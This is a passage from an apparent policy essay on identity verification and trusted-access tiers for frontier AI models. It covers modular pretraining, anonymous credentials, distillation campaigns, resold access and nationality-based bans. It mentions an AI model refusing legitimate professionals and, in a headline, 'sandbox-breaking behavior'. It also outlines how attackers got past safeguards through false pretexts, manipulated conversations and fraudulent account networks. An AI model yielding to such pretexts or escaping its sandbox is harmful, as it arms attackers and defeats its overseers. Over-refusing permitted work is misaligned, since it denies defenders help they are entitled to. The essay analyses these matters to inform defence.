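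Anthropic's programme is less open. In August, the company's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that Claude Fable still blocked life scientists' professional questions and that Anthropic was working with the US government on access for them. In September, IntuitionLabs described the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only.

The preference for institutions makes some sense because a university can supervise its staff and stop an experiment. The possible harm is also larger than in most cybersecurity work, so the threshold rule supports more caution. But a retired toxicologist who writes safety guidance at home has no obvious way to apply, even if they know more about the subject than most members of an approved laboratory.

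### Identity is not intent

A document check can establish several facts about a user, but intent is not one of them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | The applicant is probably the person named on a genuine document | What that person plans to do |
| Business registration | The firm exists and has a legal address | Whether its business is honest |
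| Security certificate or test report | The applicant has relevant skills or experience | Whether the next job is authorised |
| Hardware key | Whoever logs in has the registered device | Whether they are using it as they promised |
| Signed statement of authorised use | The applicant knows the rules and has accepted them | Whether the statement is true |

The evidence is still useful because a person who has given their real name has more to lose by attacking somebody, and false statements on an application give the company a clear reason to end access. Evidence of skill is more ambiguous, because a certificate in offensive security shows that somebody can do honest testing but could also do serious damage. The documents alone can't show how much misuse these checks prevent.

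Verifying a customer also doesn't show how the model will behave. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advises verified customers to keep these models away from sensitive systems. An honest tester's model could still cause damage by attacking a server outside the agreed test.

The programmes' group rules, such as the age limit, the list of supported regions and the exclusion of individuals from higher tiers, apply regardless of what an applicant can prove. Anthropic will read a small firm's client references, but it won't consider the same references for Red Team Access if they come from someone working alone. Excluding individuals is an easy rule to apply, and an organisation can supervise its staff while a lone researcher has no supervisor, although a two-person firm offers little more supervision.

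Members of an approved organisation can also lose their special access through no fault of their own. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose this access until the number of users falls.

### Models with abilities that a company can switch off

Companies currently enforce these tiers mostly with classifiers and refusals. The model can still write the exploit, so an unverified user who gets past the safeguards can obtain it. It would be safer to give that user a model without that ability. A company could train one model without any text on hacking, another without any on virology, and so on, but training a separate model for every kind of customer would be extremely expensive.

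Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a way to approximate several such models in one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to a network, each for one sensitive subject. At each layer where GRAM adds them, the output is

core(*x*) + *m*<sub>1</sub> × virology(*x*) + *m*<sub>2</sub> × cybersecurity(*x*) + …,

where *x* is the information reaching that layer and each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0. The training sends knowledge to the right module as follows:

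1. When the model reads general text, the shared core learns from it. Sometimes a random module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
2. When the model reads about virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
3. After training, the company turns on the modules a customer has permission to use and leaves out the rest.

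With four modules there are 16 possible combinations, so a verified tester could have cybersecurity without virology.

The researchers scored a model on each subject by comparing how well it predicted text with how well an ordinary model did at different points in training. A score of 0.95 means it did as well as the ordinary model after 95% of its training. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on story topics it was meant to retain, while separately trained models scored 0.96. It scored 0.61 on one topic it was meant to lack. That score was well above zero because a model trained without stories about deadlines can still predict much of their text from general patterns in English.

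They then trained models with 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on ordinary text and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM performed about as well as five separately trained models, using a fifth of the computing power for training. The researchers also tried to restore the missing abilities by training each model on 512 passages about the missing subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as the separate models, but a method that removed knowledge after training mostly failed to.

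GRAM also outperformed data filtering when the training data was poorly labelled. With only half of the text labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on subjects it was meant to lack, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.85 because the filter missed the unlabelled specialist text. This matters because nobody can label every page on the internet correctly.

The results are promising, but the largest model had only 5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained just one GRAM model at that size. They measured text prediction rather than success at writing exploits or designing viruses, and they did not test what happens when a company later trains the model to follow instructions. A more basic problem is that some abilities overlap too much to separate. Finding a flaw in the upload program takes much of the same knowledge whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. A company could use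 modules to withhold virology from a penetration tester quite cleanly, but it couldn't use them to separate the legitimate uses of cybersecurity from the harmful ones.

A model without its virology module might also answer a nurse's harmless question badly and give no sign that anything is missing, so a company using GRAM would need to tell users which subjects it had switched off. The company would still need KYC or something like it, because GRAM enforces a decision about who should have an ability but doesn't help the company make it.

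### Proving one fact without revealing a name

A company checking whether a user is an adult doesn't need the address on their driving licence. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on credentials that prove a single fact about a person without revealing anything else. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues applied the idea to AI in a paper on personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are human without saying who they are.

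A government office could first check each person's documents and issue them only one credential, which is stored on the person's phone with a secret number. When the person joins a website, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential. This kind of proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The phone also combines the secret number with the website's name to make a pseudonym.

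A person gets a different pseudonym on each website and keeps it every time they return. If an AI company bans somebody, they can't come back with a new email address, because their phone will produce the old pseudonym. The company never learns their name, and it can't compare records with another company to track them across websites. OpenAI's rule that each person may verify only one account has a similar purpose but requires a photo of their ID.

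People can use the same mathematics to prove other facts about themselves. Google published code in 2025 that lets people prove their age without revealing their identity. A body that certifies penetration testers could issue a credential showing that the holder is currently certified, and an AI company could then lower its estimate of the risk without learning who the tester is.

Somebody can lend or sell a phone that holds an anonymous credential, and the hidden name makes this harder to detect. Anonymous credentials also can't replace the contracts and references that Anthropic wants for Red Team Access, because those identify the firm. And a user's name may still appear in their chats. The credentials seem best suited to simple questions, such as whether a user is over 18 or has already had an account. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently accepts digital identity cards or mobile driving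 licences for its identity checks, let alone anonymous credentials.

### Privacy, cost and who is left out

Users of the current system have to trust several organisations with their documents. For Anthropic, Persona stores the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, such as during an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this information and that Persona may use it only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention. Users have no practical way to check these assurances.

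A security tester's chats may be more sensitive than the passport used to verify their identity, because the chats could describe unrepaired flaws in a client's software. Anthropic retains data from members of its cybersecurity programme to look for misuse, and by default people may review what its automated systems flag. Some organisations have exemptions, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data on infrastructure they control, but an individual with an ordinary subscription has less choice. OpenAI likewise warned that access to its more permissive models might require data retention. Companies rely on monitoring to notice when a verified user starts to behave differently, so some loss of privacy is hard to avoid.

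These checks are easier for large organisations to pass than for individuals. A bank already has registration documents, a compliance department and staff who can manage security keys, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software has to pay for a subscription and, at OpenAI, a hardware key. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and several large security firms. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits to help defenders, including smaller teams, but credits pay for using a model and don't help somebody who can't qualify for access to it.

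Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI has tried to answer this concern by promising "clear, objective criteria" and saying it doesn't think it's appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves. Yet it also judges how much each applicant could strengthen cybersecurity, a largely subjective test, and it alone decides who gets Red access.

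Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators or independent bodies define the tiers. Anyone could use the least capable systems anonymously, more capable ones could require registration and proof of identity, and the most capable would be open only to vetted organisations and purposes. A system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its intended use and safety record. Public criteria would be easier to challenge than a company's private judgment, and a tester wouldn't have to satisfy different rules at every company. But a freelance tester might still not get an exploit for the upload program, because the highest tier relies on institutions as heavily as the companies' own programmes do.

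## Does verifying users prevent misuse?

No AI company seems to have published a test of whether verifying users deters misuse. The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic run ought to deter some people, since a criminal would presumably be reluctant to hand over a passport before asking for an exploit. The evidence consists mostly of case studies, measurements of how good the alternatives are, and the experience of banks and DNA suppliers, which have checked customers for longer.

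### What a good test would measure

A company that counts misuse only on its own platform can overestimate how much misuse its identity checks prevent, because it doesn't see attackers who succeed with other tools. Suppose 200 people a month use the company's model in successful cyberattacks, and the number falls to 80 after it starts checking identities. If 90 of the 120 missing attackers switched to another tool, and 60 of them succeeded with it, the checks prevented 60 attacks a month, not 120.

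Misuse may also be growing for other reasons. If the number of would-be attackers doubled from 200 to 400 over the same period, the same check would leave 160 on the platform. Comparing that 160 with the original 200 would understate the check's effect, because without it there would have been 400.

Reported attacks have roughly doubled. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of cyberattacks that involved or probably involved AI, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from closer attention. Only 119 of its 289 entries since 2023 name the AI model, so we can't use it to tell how many attackers had passed an identity check.

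Surveys of victims avoid some of these problems but have others. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* describes polls by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos that found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring about Claude Fable 5, which launched around the time of the first poll. But the polls didn't test verification, because they had no comparison group without safeguards, and a household survey would miss most attacks on companies.

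A good test would also count the legitimate users who fail the check or give up on it, and consider what they would have done with the model. The check's effect on these users is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If a company had introduced an identity check in the same month, it might have credited the check with making the model easier for honest users to use.

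A randomised trial would resolve much of the uncertainty about whether verification prevents misuse. The company could require verification for a random half of its new customers and compare confirmed misuse in the two halves. Attackers might keep opening accounts until they got one that didn't require verification, so the company would have to randomise by something harder to replace than an email address, such as a payment card. Even then, it would learn nothing about attackers who moved to other companies unless those companies shared their data.

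### How companies caught the abusers

AI companies publish threat reports about misuse they have stopped. These reports show which kinds of evidence exposed the users, and therefore where a verified name might have helped.

The content of the chats was often enough to reveal misuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The accounts also asked ChatGPT to write and polish reports on their work, which revealed how they were trying to keep the operation secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company started with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake Israeli "expert community" run by people in Russia.

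An identity check could have helped in the Russian case, because the operators were hiding where they came from. But OpenAI would have had to check everyone who wanted help with a social media post, which is a heavy burden for catching a campaign that seems to have reached few people. Trusted access programmes check people who want help with exploits or virology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including scams, surveillance and influence operations, but Anthropic's programmes cover only two of them, cybersecurity and biology.

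In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a case in which checking identities might have been misleading. Russian operatives had set up a research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they appeared to control the centre through a fabricated identity, but they recruited real people in the region, who seem to have done its research in good faith. Those employees could have passed an identity check without lying.

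How accounts behave matters more when each request looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on commercial access from China. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and companies routinely do it with their own models. A request for careful data analysis is unremarkable until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

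Anthropic then used links between the accounts to identify who was behind them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers through request metadata (information sent with a message, other than its text), and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The names were useful, but Anthropic obtained them by investigating, and the false details people gave at sign-up would have misled it.

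In February 2026, Google reported a similar campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another that had started by early July, in which the operators extracted hidden reasoning through manipulated conversations without breaking into any database. AI companies have a commercial interest in presenting copying as a security threat, and people have accused them of taking other people's data to build their own models. The cases are still useful evidence about detection, regardless of how harmful the copying is.

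These reports can't be used to estimate how often identity checks would have helped. Companies can describe only the abusers they caught, so the reports leave out anyone who left when the site asked for a passport. Anthropic also says it chose notable and novel cases, so they aren't a sample of ordinary misuse.

Anthropic's September report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, none of it involved a Fable or Mythos model. The abusers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Stronger safeguards and verification may have kept them away from the better models. But Fable was available for only the last few months of that period, and many of the abusers may have found the older models good enough for fake dating apps and propaganda.

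### False claims, fraudulent accounts and resold access

Trusted access is best suited to catching people who falsely claim to be doing authorised work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were carrying out defensive tests. As in the nurse example, Claude had only the users' word, but these users had a strong reason to lie. A programme that requires client references and a year of business registration would at least have made them provide evidence for their claim.

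Verification might not have stopped the attackers, since a government that can staff a research centre on another continent can probably run a small security firm too. But it seems to work here mainly by making the deception slow and expensive. The firm would take time to establish, its documents would give investigators something to follow, and the AI company could cut it off after the first attack.

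Checks that are too easy to pass can make matters worse. Anthropic found that people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and startups, and it has since strengthened verification for all three. Companies like to help these groups, but honest researchers now have to prove more because of the impostors.

Misuse can also be hard to detect when it is spread across many accounts. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could exceed, so many may have looked ordinary on their own. Other accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, and one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

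A real identity check should help against such networks because it makes each banned account more expensive to replace. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $2 without a check and $100 with one. A network of 20,000 accounts would then cost $2 million to set up instead of $40,000, and each replacement would cost 50 times as much. That could ruin a petty fraudster, but an AI laboratory that expects to save far more than $2 million on research might pay. The company checking identities would therefore still need to recognise the pattern of requests.

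Resold access is harder to deal with because the person who passed the check is not the person using the model. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking tools, which they combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises an advisory from those American agencies, which found that companies copying American models sent requests through unofficial resellers and other routes, and switched routes when a provider blocked them.

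If a reseller shows a genuine passport and sells access to 40 strangers, the AI company can identify only one of its 41 users. It can ban the reseller, but this also cuts off any harmless buyers. Some of them may not know they are breaking the rules, since resellers mix buyers' traffic together. Still, the ban is easier to justify than one based on nationality, because every buyer used an account that wasn't theirs, and the harmless ones can open their own if the company serves their country.

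### What attackers can use instead

If OpenAI and Anthropic both turn someone away, that person can still download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. No company can then ban them, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. The value of verifying users therefore depends heavily on how much worse open-weight models are than the restricted ones.

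Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimates the gap between open-weight models and the leading models using an index of cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap separately on short tasks and on longer exercises in practice networks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares overall scores rather than cybersecurity alone.

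| Estimate | Open-weight model | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, model from June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, model from June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Longer cybersecurity exercises | About 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The longer exercises are probably a better guide to real attacks, which take many steps. But the gap may be closing, since AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

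In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too risky for the public and gave it only to selected organisations. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 165 on the same index. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached 160 and the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart warn, and a five-point gap may matter in practice. Even so, the public had a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview after six months.

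A six-month head start can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find a thousand serious flaws in common software, and verified defenders need four months to find and repair most of them. When an open model catches up two months later, attackers will find far less to exploit. But if thorough checks keep defenders waiting for approval during those six months, the restriction only postpones the attacks.

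The delay is also less useful when attackers don't need the newest model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to produce working exploits for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Sending out updates faster helps against such attacks, but checking the identity of Claude's users does not.

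The NCSC's findings support this. It said that the flaws attackers were exploiting were not new, that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The most advanced AI companies verify users to prevent attacks more dangerous than the kind that became more common in the autumn.

Open models are not perfect substitutes for closed ones, however, or it would be hard to explain why people pay for resold access to closed models. Some buyers may just want a low price or live where the company offers no service, but others presumably want the better model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so a company that blocks the hardest stage can still hinder them.

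All of these measurements concern cybersecurity or general ability. They don't show how much time a restriction gains in biology, or whether anyone could use that time to prepare, since a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a software update. That uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, but it also leaves companies with less evidence that their biology checks work.

### Holding a model back from everyone

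On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This is about as broad as a group rule can be, because it applies equally to nurses, penetration testers and criminals, so nobody can complain that the company has singled them out.

The pause also avoids the weaknesses of identity checks, at least for the public, because resellers have no accounts to sell. But the innocent majority loses all the help the new model could have given them, including with harmless work, and open-weight models keep improving in the meantime. By the logic of the threshold rule, the pause makes sense only if the expected harm from a release exceeds the benefit to all those people, and if better filters are likely to arrive before an equivalent open model.

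Anthropic is waiting for better filters, which judge requests, before it ends the pause, although it already runs a programme that judges people. It could already ask every user of a new model for a passport. It doesn't regard this as enough, which suggests that it sees identity checks as a supplement to filtering. During a pause on general release, Anthropic could still give a model to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview, and proof of identity would then matter a great deal to the few who could apply.

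### Evidence from banks and DNA suppliers

Banks have checked customers for decades, with discouraging results. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the worldwide policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals.

There are good objections to using this figure to measure success. Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so the total is a rough guess. More importantly, counting recovered money leaves out the crimes people didn't commit because they couldn't have spent the proceeds, the fees criminals pay to professional launderers, and the convictions that bank records made possible.

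The objections weaken Pol's conclusion but don't show that the policy works. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2% of criminal money, and even if Pol's figure were ten times too low, the true share would still be under 1%. Supporters can say that the policy has a large unseen deterrent effect, but after decades they still can't show it. AI companies could end up in the same position if they don't measure the effects of their checks from the start. The drawbacks would be easier to see, as they are in banking, where some companies have dropped whole groups of customers rather than pay to check them.

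The comparison with banks isn't exact. An AI company can read a dangerous request and refuse it, while a payment may look the same to a bank whether the money came from selling cars or cocaine. But criminals with large sums find it difficult to avoid banks, whereas hackers can avoid Anthropic by downloading a model.

DNA synthesis is closer to AI in this respect. Suppliers make DNA to order, and many check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2006, a *Guardian* journalist tested this by ordering a short piece of smallpox DNA, which a supplier posted to a house in London. The piece was far too short to be dangerous, but the supplier had not recognised what it was sending.

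A larger test suggests that the problem persisted. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. All but two shipped them. The buyer was an organisation that did no laboratory work, which a careful customer check might have caught. But a supplier that investigated the order would have found genuine biosecurity researchers behind it, so the test is better evidence of weak sequence screening than of how suppliers would treat a terrorist.

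It also shows how little one careful supplier can do alone. If 34 of the 38 suppliers had refused the order and only four had been careless, a buyer who tried them in random order would have needed about eight attempts on average to get the DNA. The roughly seven suppliers who refused first would have inconvenienced the buyer without preventing the purchase, unless one of them had reported the order.

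AI companies can likewise warn others when they refuse a user. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation attacks with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. But if one company wrongly flags a penetration tester and shares its suspicion, the tester could lose access to every model at once.

### What verification does well

Verification could plausibly deter people who have something to lose and little money to spend on hiding. Someone tempted to attack a former employer would probably hesitate to do so from an account in their own name. A foreign intelligence service would not, and neither would somebody who had bought access from a reseller. Verification is therefore likely to deter amateurs most, which is still worthwhile because there may be many more of them than experts, and AI could help them more.

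There is somewhat better evidence that verification helps trace people who misuse AI. The distillation cases show that investigators can identify people from payments and metadata even when accounts are fraudulent, and a verified name would give them one more lead. Verification also makes bans harder to evade. But tracing usually begins after someone has noticed a problem, so it is far more useful against fraud than against a weapon that somebody needs to use only once.

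The clearest measured benefit of verifying users is to people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, the model reserved for its highest tier completed almost all of them, while ordinary users got help with hardly any. Verification can therefore help defenders whom the filters would otherwise treat as criminals. To show that it also makes other people safer, OpenAI would have to count the flaws those defenders repaired.

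Some of the missing evidence is already in the companies' records. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how much confirmed misuse came from verified accounts, how their misuse rate compares with that of unverified accounts making similar requests, and how many applicants gave up or succeeded only on appeal. An outside researcher could submit test applications from honest freelancers and from invented firms, much as Edison and colleagues tested the DNA suppliers. Displacement would be harder to measure because rival companies would have to compare the people they have banned, and some of those people will have moved to models on their own computers, where no company can observe them.

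## What happens when access depends on nationality, location or ownership?

An AI company can use an identity check to learn which country issued a user's passport. Other records may show where the user lives or who owns the firm that employs them. A company or government can base a group rule on any of these facts, which often involve different countries for the same person. A Russian programmer may live in Wellington and work for a New Zealand firm, while a Briton in London may work for a Russian one. In 2026, a US government order about nationality and Anthropic's own rules about location and ownership both affected Claude users.

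| Who is asking | Did the June 2026 order exclude them? | Do Anthropic's published regional rules exclude them? |
|---|---|---|
| An American living in Moscow | No | Yes |
| A New Zealander living in Auckland | Yes | No |
| A Russian citizen in Wellington with a local employer | Yes | No |
| A Briton in London who works for a Russian company | Yes | Yes |
| A Spanish firm with a Chinese majority owner | Yes, except for any American staff | Yes |

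### An order about foreigners that shut out everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government directed it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the directive gave no details of the security concern behind it. The company switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

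The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order denied foreign attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government published little to counter it. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology might reach people who were not supposed to have it.

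Americans lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could have guessed from each user's location, but roughly 7% of people living in the United States are not citizens. If 20 million people there had been using Fable 5, and the same share were not citizens, allowing everyone who connected from the United States would have admitted about 1.4 million people whom the order excluded. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic had no time to find a better method.

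Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough to keep foreign users off Fable 5, because one account can serve many people. A bank in New York, for example, may use one account to build the model into a coding tool for 5,000 programmers, some of them foreign. Anthropic would have depended on the bank to know each programmer's nationality and separate their requests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in its guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that such rules can reach internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, Stanciuc (2026) judged selective enforcement impractical on a cloud service that many customers share.

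The order therefore harmed innocent people in two ways. Americans lost the models because Anthropic lacked individual evidence about them, whereas a nurse in Nairobi would have lost them whatever evidence she provided. Better identity checks would have helped only the Americans, and would also have made the order easier to sustain, since the government's own voters would have had less reason to complain. Some people favour verification because it frees honest users from group rules, but it also makes nationality rules enforceable.

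Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Baran reports that Lutnick's letter cited commitments of this kind and reserved the right to bring the controls back.

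None of these changes involved nationality. The government dropped its rule based on users' identity and settled for one based on their requests, which treats a programmer in Ohio and a programmer in Lagos alike. This suggests nationality was never a good measure of the danger. The order could still have made sense as an emergency stop if the department could act faster against foreign access than against a model as a whole. But it lasted 18 days, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was hindering legitimate defensive work.

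Some observers doubted security was the real motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own models as dangerous. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its concern extended beyond Anthropic. That request at least selected users by vetting them rather than excluding every foreigner.

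The order also locked out employees Anthropic had already chosen to trust, some of whom had presumably helped build the models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. If even a few did, they would take with them some of the knowledge the order was meant to keep from China.

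### Rules about who owns the customer

Anthropic's own restrictions are older and narrower. It already banned use in unsupported countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 it extended the ban to firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries. According to RTÉ, the rule applied to these firms "regardless of where they operate". A Chinese company could no longer use Claude by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

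According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic argued that an authoritarian state can legally force companies under its control to share data and work with its intelligence agencies, so these companies could use Claude to build military tools or to train rival models by distillation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that the policy was in line with the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technological sanctions on China. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

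Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the November 2026 version of Anthropic's supported-regions page was identical to the May version, although many Russian outlets reported in November that the rules on access to Claude were about to get stricter. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), for example, described a block from 12 November on organisations under Russian control, including those that reach Claude through cloud platforms. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of its changes clarify existing rules.

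The terms now in force exclude three sets of customers, by Meduza's account:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
- companies registered in one, together with their employees, even those who work in a supported country;
- companies in which people or organisations from an unsupported region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

This summary is somewhat broader than the 2025 reports, which mentioned majority ownership by companies. A shareholder can control a firm with less than half its shares, and "people" could include an individual founder. The rule may have widened between September 2025 and May 2026, or journalists may have paraphrased the same text differently. Meduza's comparison shows only that nothing changed in November.

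Indirect ownership can be hard to measure as well. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Berlin. The Chinese company's share of the Berlin firm's profits is 36%, but it can appoint the holding company's directors, and they can appoint the Berlin firm's. If the worry is that the Berlin firm could be compelled to act, control matters more than the share of profits, so the firm should count as Chinese-controlled.

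The rules have also failed to keep out some excluded customers. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its usage policy or commercial terms. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans written for Chinese readers, puts that at between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion and assumes that users in China contributed a large part. The figure covers every kind of violation, so nobody outside the company can tell how much came from China. It does show that Anthropic can earn a lot from customers it excludes before it catches them.

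OpenAI also restricts access by country. In July 2024 it began blocking developers' traffic from China and other places that are not on its published list of supported countries. The identity check it introduced for organisations in 2025 asked for a document from a supported country, which could exclude an emigrant whose passport was issued elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported on 11 November that OpenAI would begin screening outside services that give their users direct access to its models on 20 November. That rule targets resellers, which can give people in blocked countries access to the models.

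### What the passport cases establish

Users in Georgia and Armenia, as well as the subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their Claude accounts after showing Russian documents. Their reports and the company's statements support different conclusions.

| What users reported | What Anthropic has said or published |
|---|---|
| Accounts closed immediately after users uploaded a Russian passport | It may ask some users for ID for security, safety and legal reasons |
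| A ban on a Russian citizen with a four-year New Zealand visa | Its rules list supported places and don't mention citizenship |
| A letter to a user in Georgia that cited "a large number of signals" and a human review | No public comment on the complaints by the end of October |
| Chinese passports that passed, failed, or passed and then failed | No total for identity checks or closures by 12 November |

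If an account works for months and closes moments after its owner uploads a passport, the passport probably contributed to the closure, but it may have confirmed an existing suspicion. Anthropic can start a check because somebody has connected from an unsupported area or resold access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A Russian who once logged in while visiting family in Moscow might therefore face a check, and the passport might then look like proof that they live there.

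Meduza reported that the bans affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, which fits this explanation. Anthropic may have been treating a passport as evidence of residence unless the user could prove otherwise. That would be a location rule that uses nationality as a proxy. For the man in New Zealand, whose visa was evidently not enough, the result was the same as a ban on Russian citizens.

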